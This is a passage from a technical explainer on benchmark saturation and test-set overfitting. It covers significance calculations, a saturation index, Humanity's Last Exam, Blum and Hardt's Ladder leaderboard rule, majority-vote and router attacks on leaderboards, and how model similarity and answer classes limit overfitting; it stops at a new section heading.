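In programming tests, the equivalent of a wrong label is a faulty automatic check. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions, according to Akhtar and colleagues. Of the 60 language benchmarks in their own study, 40 had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination. These 40 were saturated more often than the others, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the problems may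 not have caused the saturation.

### How many questions does it take to separate two models?

Suppose two models have scores s₁ and s₂ on n questions each. The standard error of the difference is

*SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) / n )*

A difference is significant at the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 times as large as this. Solving for n gives

*n = 1.96² × (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) / (s₁ − s₂)²*

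Because the gap is squared in the denominator, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. The table gives the smallest number of questions at which an observed gap is significant.

| Scores of the two models (%) | Gap (points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 89 and 91 | 2 | 1,700 |
| 89.5 and 90.5 | 1 | 6,900 |
| 89.9 and 90.1 | 0.2 | 173,000 |
| 90 and 95 | 5 | 210 |
| 99 and 99.5 | 0.5 | 2,300 |
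| 99.9 and 99.95 | 0.05 | 23,000 |

In each of the last three rows, the better model makes half as many errors as the other, but detecting this difference takes about ten times as many questions whenever the error rate falls to a tenth. A benchmark with a fixed number of questions will therefore lose the ability to separate the best models even if they keep improving steadily and nobody overfits. Comparing models question by question reduces the number of questions needed, as Yadav and Bottou showed for MNIST, but the models also disagree on fewer questions as their scores approach the maximum.

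### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar and colleagues turned this reasoning into a saturation index and applied it to 60 text benchmarks for language models. They chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports AI developers published between 2022 and 2025, then added others to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top five scores.

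The index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the standard error of that gap:

*R = (best score − fifth-best score) / SE*
*index = exp(−R²)*

If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows beyond what chance would produce, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

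The result depends heavily on the researchers' decision to replace the number of questions, n, with its square root when calculating the standard error. They did this to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, since sizes range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. But it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. If the top five models on such a test score from 91% down to 89%, the standard error with the square root, which is the default, is 4.2 points, R is 0.47 and the index is 0.80, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.42 points, R is 4.7 and the index is practically zero, because the test easily separates these models.

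The same recalculation changes the picture for five benchmarks whose figures Akhtar and colleagues give in detail.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with the square root | R with all questions | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
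| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.001 |

Counting all the questions moves LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from high saturation to almost none, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from very high to low. MATH-500's R of 1.4 is still below the 1.96 needed for significance, though. The cut-offs make sense only when used with the square root.

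A larger standard error has some justification, because scores also vary with the wording of the instructions and the testing setup, and leaderboards often mix results from different setups. But the square root isn't based on any measurement of this extra noise, and it inflates the error most for the largest tests.

The paper's sensitivity analysis shows the same weakness. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The share was 23.3% when they ignored benchmark size and 48.3% when they compared the top three models instead of the top five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks compare in saturation than of how many are saturated.

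Another limitation is that the index doesn't measure the distance to the ceiling. The formula uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so it doesn't separate saturation from stagnation, where the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has the highest index in the table, but its top scores are only about 79%. Stagnation can also end, as Akhtar and colleagues show in their conference slides with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models stalled until new kinds of models broke through.

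### Does age or secrecy make a difference?

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The other was size. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions.

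Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeatedly optimising models against a fixed test brings the top scores closer together. But older tests would also saturate if models simply got better, as in the logistic example, and the researchers say their analysis cannot identify the cause. Citation count, a rough measure of how heavily people use a benchmark, had no significant relation to saturation once they allowed for the benchmark's age. If overuse were the main cause, we might expect a clearer relation.

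They also found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public and private test sets. According to the slides, private test sets have "no protective effect", but the sample included only four private benchmarks, which is far too few to show that. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

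A benchmark with private answers may saturate as fast as a public one but still give more trustworthy scores before it does. Keeping the answers private is meant to prevent inflated scores, and it can't stop models from mastering the task.

Some other supposed safeguards also did little to prevent saturation. Benchmarks that require free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks in several languages looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts, however, seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

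### Humanity's Last Exam

The current pace of improvement is easiest to see on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to resist saturation. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created it because models were quickly reaching near-perfect scores on existing tests. It has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

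A test separates models poorly when scores are very low, as well as when they are very high, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam were very low at first. The best model in the original paper, from early 2025, scored 8%. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard from that April, the top model scored 18.6%, but seven models with scores from 6.6% to 8.6% tied for fourth place because their margins of error overlapped.

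By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The ratio of right to wrong answers had risen about 33-fold in 22 months, though some of the rise may be due to the tools. If the ratio kept growing at that rate and the answer key were perfect, the score would be about 95% a year later.

Some of the exam's questions and answers are faulty, which can bias scores and distort comparisons between models. After reports that a considerable number of questions had faults, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the questions, repaired some and published a revised version. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced a new version of its overall index in October 2026, it reported that Claude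 Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam under "Legacy Evaluations", together with MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The exam was meant to be the last of its kind, but it joined that list in less than two years, while its top score was still well short of 100%.

Refining a test gives it cleaner answers, which raises the highest achievable score and removes some of the noise, but it also leaves fewer questions, so chance affects the scores more. Two models scoring near 68% must differ by about 4.1 points on 1,000 questions for the difference to be statistically significant, compared with 2.6 points on 2,500.

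### What is left near the ceiling

A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the top models or show their further progress, but it can still rank the others. The five best models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, too close to put in order, but a small new model that gets 80% is worse than all of them by a margin too large to be chance. A developer can also use a saturated test to check that a cheaper or updated model has not lost an old skill. The absolute score also remains informative, provided that the questions are sound and the models have not seen them before.

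The errors that remain on a nearly solved benchmark can show where a model is weak. Google DeepMind built *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) for this purpose, using questions that people find easy. Its 544 prompts come in families of four related variants. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right in a single attempt. When a model had to answer consistently across a whole family to get credit, the five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

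Much of the drop to 85.8% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will meet that requirement 89% of the time. The stricter score mostly makes small error rates easier to see and shows how they add up over several questions. The test also overstates how often models fail in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected prompts on which a failure would be surprising.

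How much these last few errors matter depends on how the model is used. In a task with 100 steps that must all go right, a model that is 98% reliable at each step succeeds 13% of the time, and one that is 99.8% reliable succeeds 82% of the time. On a test of 500 questions, the two would be only nine questions apart. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives less weight to trick questions that strong models still get wrong, and suggests that in longer tasks the models will often notice and correct such mistakes. A test of single answers can't show whether they do, since it gives the model no chance to correct a mistake.

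Epoch AI says the classic benchmark format is obsolete. That format uses short text questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can still answer better than models. Epoch AI proposes dropping at least one of these features. Some of its suggested tests have no maximum score, such as measuring how much faster a model can make a program run. Others use problems that nobody has solved but whose proposed solutions a computer can check. Such a test can still measure progress after models surpass the best human experts, but with only a few problems, each result is more like a case study than part of an average.

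## Does ignoring small improvements protect the test set?

The majority-vote attack works because the attacker learns the exact score of every submission, including those that set no record. A leaderboard that reports only clear new records reveals much less, and in theory its test set can stay reliable through a huge number of adaptive submissions. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may get the same protection by paying attention only to clear records. This is most plausible for benchmarks with a single overall score, and less so where researchers compare models on many criteria. There is little direct evidence that researchers ignore smaller improvements.

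### How the Ladder works

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, is a rule for running a leaderboard. The host chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of the best score shown so far. For each submission, the host then does the following:

1. Compute the model's score on the hidden test labels.
2. Compare it with the stored best score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, store it as the new best and show it to the submitter.
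4. Otherwise, show the submitter the old best score again.

Here is an invented example with a step of one point (all scores in percent).

| Submission | Score on the test set | Stored best score | What the submitter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3 | none | 90 |
| 2 | 90.8 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 91.2 | 90 | 91 |
| 5 | 91.9 | 91 | 91 |
| 6 | 92.4 | 91 | 92 |

Submissions 2 and 3 get the same reply, although one is almost seven points better than the other. In the same way, once someone has submitted a decent model, an attacker can't tell a coin-tossing model that scored 50.4% from one that scored 49.6%.

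The Ladder only has to keep the displayed best score close to the highest true accuracy of any model submitted so far. It does not have to score every model accurately, so the limit of about n² adaptive questions on n test examples does not apply to it.

### Why rare records leak little

The tree of models that a researcher might submit is far smaller under the Ladder than on an ordinary leaderboard. Most submissions get the old best score back, which tells the researcher only that they did not set a clear record. Every record raises the stored score by at least one step, so there can be only about 1/η records, however many models people submit. Anyone who knows which submissions set records, and with what scores, can work out every reply the researcher received. By Blum and Hardt's count, the tree for k submissions therefore holds at most

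*(4k/η)^(1/η + 2)*

models. For 1,000 submissions and steps of five points, that is about 10¹⁰⁸. On an ordinary leaderboard with 10,000 test examples, the tree could hold about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. Applying the union bound to the smaller tree gives

*P(|displayed best − true best| > ε + η) ≤ 2·(4k/η)^(1/η + 2)·exp(−2ε²n)*

Larger steps allow fewer records, so less information leaks, but they also make the displayed score coarser. The coarseness adds an error of about η, and the leaked information adds one of about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). The best compromise makes the two about equal, which gives a total error of order

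*(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)*

With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the best step size is five or six points. The displayed best score is then within about 16 points of the truth with 95% probability. A million submissions would widen that margin only to about 19 points. For an ordinary leaderboard, the margin after 1,000 submissions was 68 points.

So the number of submissions matters very little under the Ladder, just as it matters very little for models chosen in advance. But a guarantee of 16 points is much too loose to explain why the replications found at most a few points of overfitting.

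Halving the error also takes about eight times as many test examples, compared with four times for models chosen in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced the factor of eight to about 5.7 with a randomised version of the rule. He also showed that any further improvement would mean progress on the general problem of adaptive data analysis, where researchers had been stuck for years.

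The attacks tried against the Ladder on large test sets do much less damage than the guarantee allows. In their Kaggle simulation, Blum and Hardt let the attacker combine all the random submissions that had set records, and the final score was inflated by no more than one would expect from the luckiest random model. Each record makes the next one harder to reach, so only about seven of 1,000 random models would set a record even if any improvement counted. This leaves the attacker very few lucky models to combine.

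Blum and Hardt also designed a version that needs no fixed step size. It compares the new model with the previous best on each test example and accepts a new record if the new model's lead exceeds one standard error of the difference. If exactly one of the two models is right on 200 of 10,000 images, a lead of about 14 images is enough. A model that was no better would pass by luck about 15% of the time.

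They applied this version to the submissions from the Kaggle photo-quality contest. Within the top ten, only the sixth and eighth places changed in the final ranking, and only the fifth to seventh in the public ranking. The Ladder would therefore have reduced the contest's accuracy very little. However, the entrants had already made their submissions, so the experiment can't show how they would have responded to less feedback.

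### Small test sets and multiple accounts

Each new record still reveals something about the test set, and an attacker can use this when the test set is small. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with simulated data containing 1,000 measurements unrelated to the number a model had to predict. The public leaderboard used only about 40 examples. The attacker submitted one model for each measurement and kept the measurement whose model set the last record. He then tried adding each of the other measurements to it, and again kept the one whose addition set the last record.

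After ten rounds, the attacker's model had an error of about 0.4 on the leaderboard, on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1. On fresh data its expected error was still close to 1. The Ladder did not prevent this because each round could produce new records, and each record showed the attacker a measurement that happened to fit the test examples. In a similar experiment on data from an Alzheimer's contest, a stricter rule for what counted as a record considerably reduced the overfitting. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also proposed that the host report an average over random resamples of the test set instead of the actual score.

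The Ladder also becomes less effective when one person has several accounts, because each account can have its own series of records. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Similarly, if a hundred research groups each try to beat their own previous best and then publish what they learned, they have up to a hundred series of records to learn from.

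### Do researchers behave as if the Ladder were in place?

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet's validation set had no such rule, and anyone could compute exact scores. Blum and Hardt argue that the rule may still help explain why overfitting is sometimes not a major problem. If researchers use the test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best, they "effectively simulate our algorithm".

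This requires researchers to ignore both models that fail to set a record and records that beat the old one by only a little. They have an incentive to do at least some of this. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), a critique of leaderboards for language tasks, points out that a leaderboard rewards a gain in accuracy only if the model moves up in rank. But a gain of a hundredth of a point can move a model up, so the same incentive encourages researchers to care about tiny records.

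Researchers do publish small gains. Cutout's gain of 0.12 points on the old CIFAR-10 images, for example, was far smaller than the steps of several points that the Ladder's guarantee requires. Researchers may follow a looser version of the rule, such as requiring a lead of one standard error, but the 16-point guarantee does not apply to that version.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) expect the full explanation to combine several causes, including ignoring small improvements. They point out that the Ladder's bound, which counts every model in the tree as a separate chance to overfit, becomes tighter if many of those models make similar predictions.

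### Researchers with limited memory

Researchers may also learn less from a test set because they make limited use of old feedback. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) describes a researcher by a state of knowledge, which changes with every score she sees and determines what she tries next. An unrestricted researcher can remember every score exactly. The paper studies two kinds of restricted researcher, based loosely on well-known human biases.

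A *progressive* analyst gives more weight to recent results. The effect of any difference in her earlier knowledge shrinks by at least a factor λ in each round. If λ is 0.9, for example, a score has at most 1% of its original influence after 44 rounds. Assuming that she stores her knowledge with limited precision, a score eventually has no effect at all. If this takes K rounds, her error after t rounds is at most of order

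*√( K·log(t) / n )*

which grows almost as slowly as for models chosen in advance. If λ is very close to 1, K is about as large as t, and the bound returns to the ordinary adaptive rate of √(t/n).

A *conservative* analyst relies mainly on early results and responds less and less to new ones. Her error also grows only slowly with the number of rounds, but this guarantee requires the host to add noise to the scores, which ordinary leaderboards do not do. The guarantee for progressive analysts requires only rounded scores.

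Some kinds of forgetting may not protect the test set. Zrnic and Hardt prove that a researcher who can see only her last few models and scores may overfit as badly as one who sees everything, because she can build older results into her next model. Something similar happens on real benchmarks, where a team working in 2018 may have forgotten the scores from 2014 but may still start from a design that those scores made popular.

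Zrnic and Hardt present the human biases as analogies and do not measure λ for any researcher. Their definitions fit some algorithms better than they fit people. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, meets their definition of a conservative analyst when it takes smaller and smaller steps. This may help explain why it overfits less than its repeated use of the same data would suggest.

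### With several criteria, many models can be best

The Ladder assumes there is one best model. Many current benchmarks instead report separate scores for mathematics, coding, safety or cost, and users disagree about how much each should count. Allouah and Duchi studied a leaderboard on which users choose the weights. Each model has a profile, a list of its losses on the criteria (lower is better). A user names weights that add up to 1, and the host reports the lowest weighted loss of any model so far.

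Their example has two criteria and three models, which developers submit in the order shown.

| Model | Loss on criterion 1 | Loss on criterion 2 | Loss with equal weights | Loss if only criterion 2 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Model A is the best when it arrives because there are no other models yet. B then beats A by 0.1 with equal weights. C is worse than B with equal weights, so an ordinary Ladder with those weights would reveal nothing about C. But for a user who cares only about criterion 2, C beats both earlier models by at least 0.3. Each model was the best by a clear margin under some weighting when it arrived, so the host had to reveal something about all three.

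Allouah and Duchi define the *frontier capacity* as the largest number of models that can arrive one after another, each of them best by a given margin under some allowed weighting. With a margin of 0.1 and losses between 0 and 1, it is 11 for a single criterion. With ten criteria, it is 101 if users may compare models on any one criterion but not combine them. If users may combine the criteria freely, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

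This determines how large the test set must be. For a fixed accuracy and k submissions, the size grows as

- log k, if the number of criteria is fixed
- √k, once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k

With enough criteria, reporting only the best score requires a test set that grows as √k, the same rate as for answering general adaptive questions with added noise.

The proof shows how an analyst can get the host to answer any question about the data. She takes the next profile in a long sequence of models that each become best, and shifts its losses slightly up or down according to the answer to her question. The host must report the new best score for that model's weighting, and she can read the answer from it. If the host names only the winner and not its score, she can still narrow down the answer by submitting pairs of models, one with a known score and one with an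 unknown score, and seeing which wins.

Allouah and Duchi also designed the Frontier Ladder, which stores a new profile only if it is clearly better under some weighting, and adds noise to what it stores. It achieves the log k rate when the number of criteria is fixed, but no rule can avoid the √k rate when there are enough criteria. The theory doesn't give usable values for the constants, so we can't use it to judge whether ten criteria are few or many for a real benchmark.

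### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

To test whether the problem can arise with real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four benchmarks that combine several language tasks. They split the questions into a reused set, which provided the feedback, and a held-out set, which stood in for fresh data. They used separate questions to choose two real models that made different mistakes.

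The attacker then built thousands of routers, which are rules that send each question to one of the two models, in this case at random. After submitting them all, the attacker combined the routers that looked good into a final router by majority vote. As in the basic majority-vote attack, only this last submission depended on the feedback.

The experiment compared two kinds of feedback:

- **Undominated task profiles.** One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The leaderboard shows a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission dominates it.
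- **New overall records.** The leaderboard shows only a router's overall score, and only if it beats every earlier one.

A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The table shows how often this happened in 250 trials on each benchmark, and how many random routers produced any feedback.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | False winners, undominated profiles (%) | False winners, overall records (%) | Routers with feedback, profiles | Routers with feedback, records |
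|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2 | 56.0 | 1,018 | 2.2 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4 | 76.0 | 529 | 2.3 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2 | 0.8 | 12,964 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 1,787 | 1.8 |
| Average | | | 95.2 | 48.5 | | |

The attacker submitted 2,048 models on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. The final router never came first on the held-out questions, so every apparent win was false.

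Showing undominated profiles gave the attacker hundreds or thousands of lucky routers to combine, whereas showing overall records gave about two. On HELM Lite, the random routers almost never beat the real models' best overall score, so the attacker had almost none to combine.

The 48.5% rate came from feedback with no margin, so a router could set a record with any improvement, however small. It therefore doesn't show that the Ladder fails with a single overall score. When Allouah and Duchi required a lead of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the rate with a single overall score fell from 56.0% to 8.4%. With profiles, where a router needed such a lead under at least one weighting, it fell only from 93.2% to 66.8%. So ignoring small improvements helps, but much less when there are many ways to be best. Very large margins also hide real improvements.

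The attack shows that the protection can fail, but it doesn't show that ordinary development makes it fail. Developers do not normally submit 32,768 random combinations of two models and take a vote. The attacker also needed two models near the top of the leaderboard whose errors differed in useful ways. If real models mostly improve on all tasks together, as Ho and colleagues' joint fit suggests, far fewer of them may become best under some new weighting than the theory allows. Allouah and Duchi mention this as a possible reason why benchmarks might remain reliable in practice.

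Their result is also consistent with the replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where researchers mostly competed on a single accuracy score. But it is a reason not to assume that benchmarks with many scores have the same protection.

### How developers actually use scores

To find out how much of this danger is real, researchers would have to trace which comparisons led developers to change their models, then test whether the gains held up on fresh data. The available evidence on behaviour is less direct. The Kaggle contests showed little overfitting, even though entrants saw the exact score of each submission. We would expect this result if entrants ignored small differences, but also if they used all the scores in some harmless way.

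Some developers clearly see more results than the public does. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Companies could test several private variants of a model there, publish only the best one, and still learn from the variants they withdrew. The paper warns that this can lead to overfitting and recommends that companies disclose how many variants they tested. Chatbot Arena collects new votes instead of reusing a fixed test set, so it is better evidence of how developers use feedback than of how fast a test set wears out.

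Developers may not need detailed feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), AI research agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did about as well on eight datasets as they did with more detailed feedback.

In automatic tuning, we know how the scores are used. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes experiments with SMAC, a program that uses the results of earlier settings, including poor ones, to choose the next. Performance was often worse on a separate test set than on the data used for tuning, especially with about 1,000 examples or fewer. But the size of the drop did not correlate with the number of tuning rounds. SMAC does not ignore small differences, so if more rounds did not make the overfitting worse, something else probably limited it.

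## Do similar models and many answer classes limit overfitting?

Two other explanations do not depend on how researchers respond to scores. Competing models get mostly the same examples right and wrong, so a test set that happens to be easy affects them all in much the same way. And when a task has many possible answers, researchers learn less about the right ones from each score. Both effects are real, but the guarantees they give are too weak to explain why benchmarks stay useful after so much reuse. Similarity between models helps most with the simpler problem of telling which of two models is better.

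### How alike are competing models?

Mania and colleagues define the similarity of two models as the share of examples on which both are right or both are wrong. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ, because the score is the same either way. If models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ made their mistakes independently, their similarity would be

*a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)*

Accurate models are therefore similar even by chance. For 66 ImageNet models, independent mistakes would give an average similarity of 0.62, but the measured average was 0.85. Twenty designs from an automatic search on CIFAR-10 had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 0.975, compared with 0.938 for independent mistakes. In both cases, the average similarity was about 60% of the way from the value for independent mistakes to the value for identical mistakes.

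Similar models can still differ in quality. At a similarity of 0.85, one model can lead another by as much as 15 points.

### How similarity tightens the union bound

If two models are near-copies, the union bound counts almost the same piece of luck twice. Mania and colleagues' proof avoids some of the double counting:

1. Choose a small number N of reference models, so that each of the k models has a similarity of at least η with one of them.
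2. Use the ordinary union bound to limit the chance that any reference model's score is off by more than ε/2.
3. If a model's score is off by ε while its reference is off by less than ε/2, the difference between the two scores must be off by at least ε/2. On each example this difference is −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 on at least a share η of all examples, so chance has little room to change it.

Adding the two kinds of failure gives

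*P(any of the k scores is off by ε or more) ≤ 2N·exp(−nε²/2) + 2k·exp(−(nε/4)·ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η))))*

The full number of models, k, appears only in the second term, which shrinks as similarity rises.

For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and a margin of one point, this formula is too loose to guarantee anything, so Mania and colleagues calculated the probabilities numerically. The table shows how many models, chosen in advance, could all have scores within one point of their true accuracy with 95% probability. The last column shows the margin that the plain union bound would need for the same number of models.

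| Assumption about the models | Number of models | Margin with the plain union bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257,397 | 1.00 |
| Every pair has a similarity of at least 0.85 | about 1 million | 1.05 |
| All models get the easy images right and err independently on the rest | about 100 million | 1.2 |

The assumption in the last row is only roughly true. All 66 models got the same 27.8% of the images right, which fits the idea that some images are easy. But they also all got the same 4.7% wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Mania and colleagues expect this extra agreement to make the true number even larger.

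Widening the margin slightly would have the same effect as a fourfold or even 400-fold increase. The main danger is adaptive reuse, where the bound must cover the whole tree of possible models. Mania and colleagues show that if few enough reference models can stand in for the tree, the error grows only about as fast as it would with noisy scores. But each model would have to be extremely similar to its reference. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 rounds, it would have to match the reference on all but about two examples in a million, and the margin would still be 34 points.

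Similarity may still make accidental overfitting less likely. The majority-vote attack combines models that guess by coin toss and agree on only half the examples, so each contributes different lucky guesses. A thousand variants of one network would mostly share the same lucky guesses, so a vote among them would inflate the score much less.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 90% of 10,000 questions right and model B gets 89%. How strong the evidence for A is depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If d is the share of such questions and g is the gap between the scores, the standard error of the gap is

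*SE = √( (d − g²) / n )*

If the models made their mistakes independently, exactly one would be right on 18.8% of the questions. The standard error of the gap between them would be 0.43 points, so the one-point gap would be about 2.3 standard errors. If exactly one is right on only 3% of the questions, or 300 questions, then A is right on 200 of them and B on the other 100. The standard error is then 0.17 points, and the same gap is about 5.8 standard errors.

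If researchers fixed their comparisons in advance, the first result would be significant at the 95% level only if they made at most two comparisons, while the second would be significant even if they made about six million. Yadav and Bottou used the same reasoning to explain why the ranking of models on MNIST held up better than their error rates.

When two models have nearly equal accuracy, testing both on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed by a share ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the example with 3% disagreement, ρ is 0.84. If ρ were 0.6, roughly the level among the ImageNet models, the gap between A and B would be about 3.7 standard errors.

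However, pairing doesn't correct for adaptive choice. A model built from random guesses that reached 60% through the majority-vote attack would easily pass a paired test against a model that scored 55% without the attack.

### Why more classes weaken the attack

A wrong answer reveals a picture's label when there are only two classes, but rules out just one possibility when there are 1,000. Feldman and colleagues worked out how much this limits an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels.

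Take any list of answers written down in advance. With m equally likely classes, it gets each picture right with probability 1/m, and for large m its score varies much less than it would with two classes. As in the tree of possible models, k scores can lead the attacker to at most (n + 1)ᵏ final lists. Applying the union bound to all of them shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*gain over guessing < 2·max{ √(b/(mn)), b/n }, where b = k·ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)*

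While the first expression is larger, the number of submissions needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to m, so ten times as many classes require ten times as many submissions. Once the second is larger, the number of classes no longer matters. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes, that happens after only five submissions, so this guarantee does little to explain why ImageNet has stayed useful for so long.

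Extra classes weaken the attack that Feldman and colleagues designed. The attacker submits random lists of labels and then takes a vote on each picture, giving more weight to lists with higher scores. As in the cat-and-dog attack, the right label gets a small surplus of votes, but with m classes it has to get more votes than each of m − 1 wrong labels. With 1,000 random lists and 10,000 pictures, the attack would raise the score from 50% to about 62% if there are two classes, but only from 10% to about 16% if there are ten.

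In theory, this attack gains at least an amount proportional to √k/(m√n) once k is large enough. If it gains no more than that, it would need 100 times as many submissions to achieve the same gain with ten times as many classes. Under the upper bound, it would need only ten times as many. Feldman and colleagues could not close this gap between the bounds. In their simulations, the number of submissions needed grew slightly faster than the number of classes.

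### How many classes does ImageNet really have?

A real developer starts with a model that does better than guessing, so Feldman and colleagues gave their attacker the predictions of a standard ImageNet model with 75.1% accuracy, including the probability it assigned to each class. They tried three versions of the attack, each with 5,200 submissions.

| What the attacker does | Gain in test score (points) |
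|---|---|
| Considers every image and every class | 0.42 |
| Attacks only the 10,000 images on which the model is least confident | 1.44 |
| On those images, considers only the model's two best guesses | 3.0 |

The last version turns a task with 1,000 classes into one with two. It works because one of the model's top two guesses is right for 85.3% of the images. A three-point gain is still small for so many submissions. An attacker who started from random guesses on a two-class test of 50,000 images could gain about 13 points with the same number of submissions.

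Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the hard examples and the plausible labels for each. For a photograph of a terrier, the plausible labels may be two or three similar breeds. Having fewer plausible labels makes the attack easier, but a good starting model leaves fewer examples on which an attacker can improve accuracy.

Having many answer classes can't be the main explanation for limited overfitting, because two-class tasks lack that protection and Kaggle competitions showed little overfitting on them too.

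### Why are the models so alike?

Similarity between models should persist after a change in model design if it comes from the images, but a new approach could reduce it if it comes from how researchers train their models.

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence for the first possibility. They trained variants of one ImageNet network, changing the architecture, the training settings or the order of the data. Whatever they changed, agreement between models was about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then compared 11 very different models and found that 46.0% of the images were "trivial", meaning practically all the models got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible". When they removed both groups, agreement dropped sharply, often to near zero.

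Part of that drop follows from the method, because removing images on which nearly all the models agree leaves those on which some must disagree. Any particular pair of models could still have agreed on them, though. People shown one trivial and one impossible image also picked the trivial one as easier 81% of the time, so the images themselves probably account for much of the similarity between models. No model can gain by luck on a trivial image.

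The errors a model makes also depend on how it was trained. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 models, mostly within a narrow range of accuracy. Models' errors differed least when only the random starting point of training changed, more when the architecture changed, and most when the training objective or training data changed. Combining the predictions of an ordinary ImageNet network (76.5% accuracy) and ALIGN, a model trained on images and captions from the web (75.5%), raised accuracy to 83.4%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found such high similarity partly because the best models had all been trained in similar ways.

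A new kind of model would therefore weaken the protection that similarity provides, but the damage should be limited. For models chosen in advance, the plain union bound still applies in the worst case, and it covers hundreds of thousands of models on ImageNet. Comparing old and new kinds of model would require more questions, because their errors would overlap less.

### How alike are language models?

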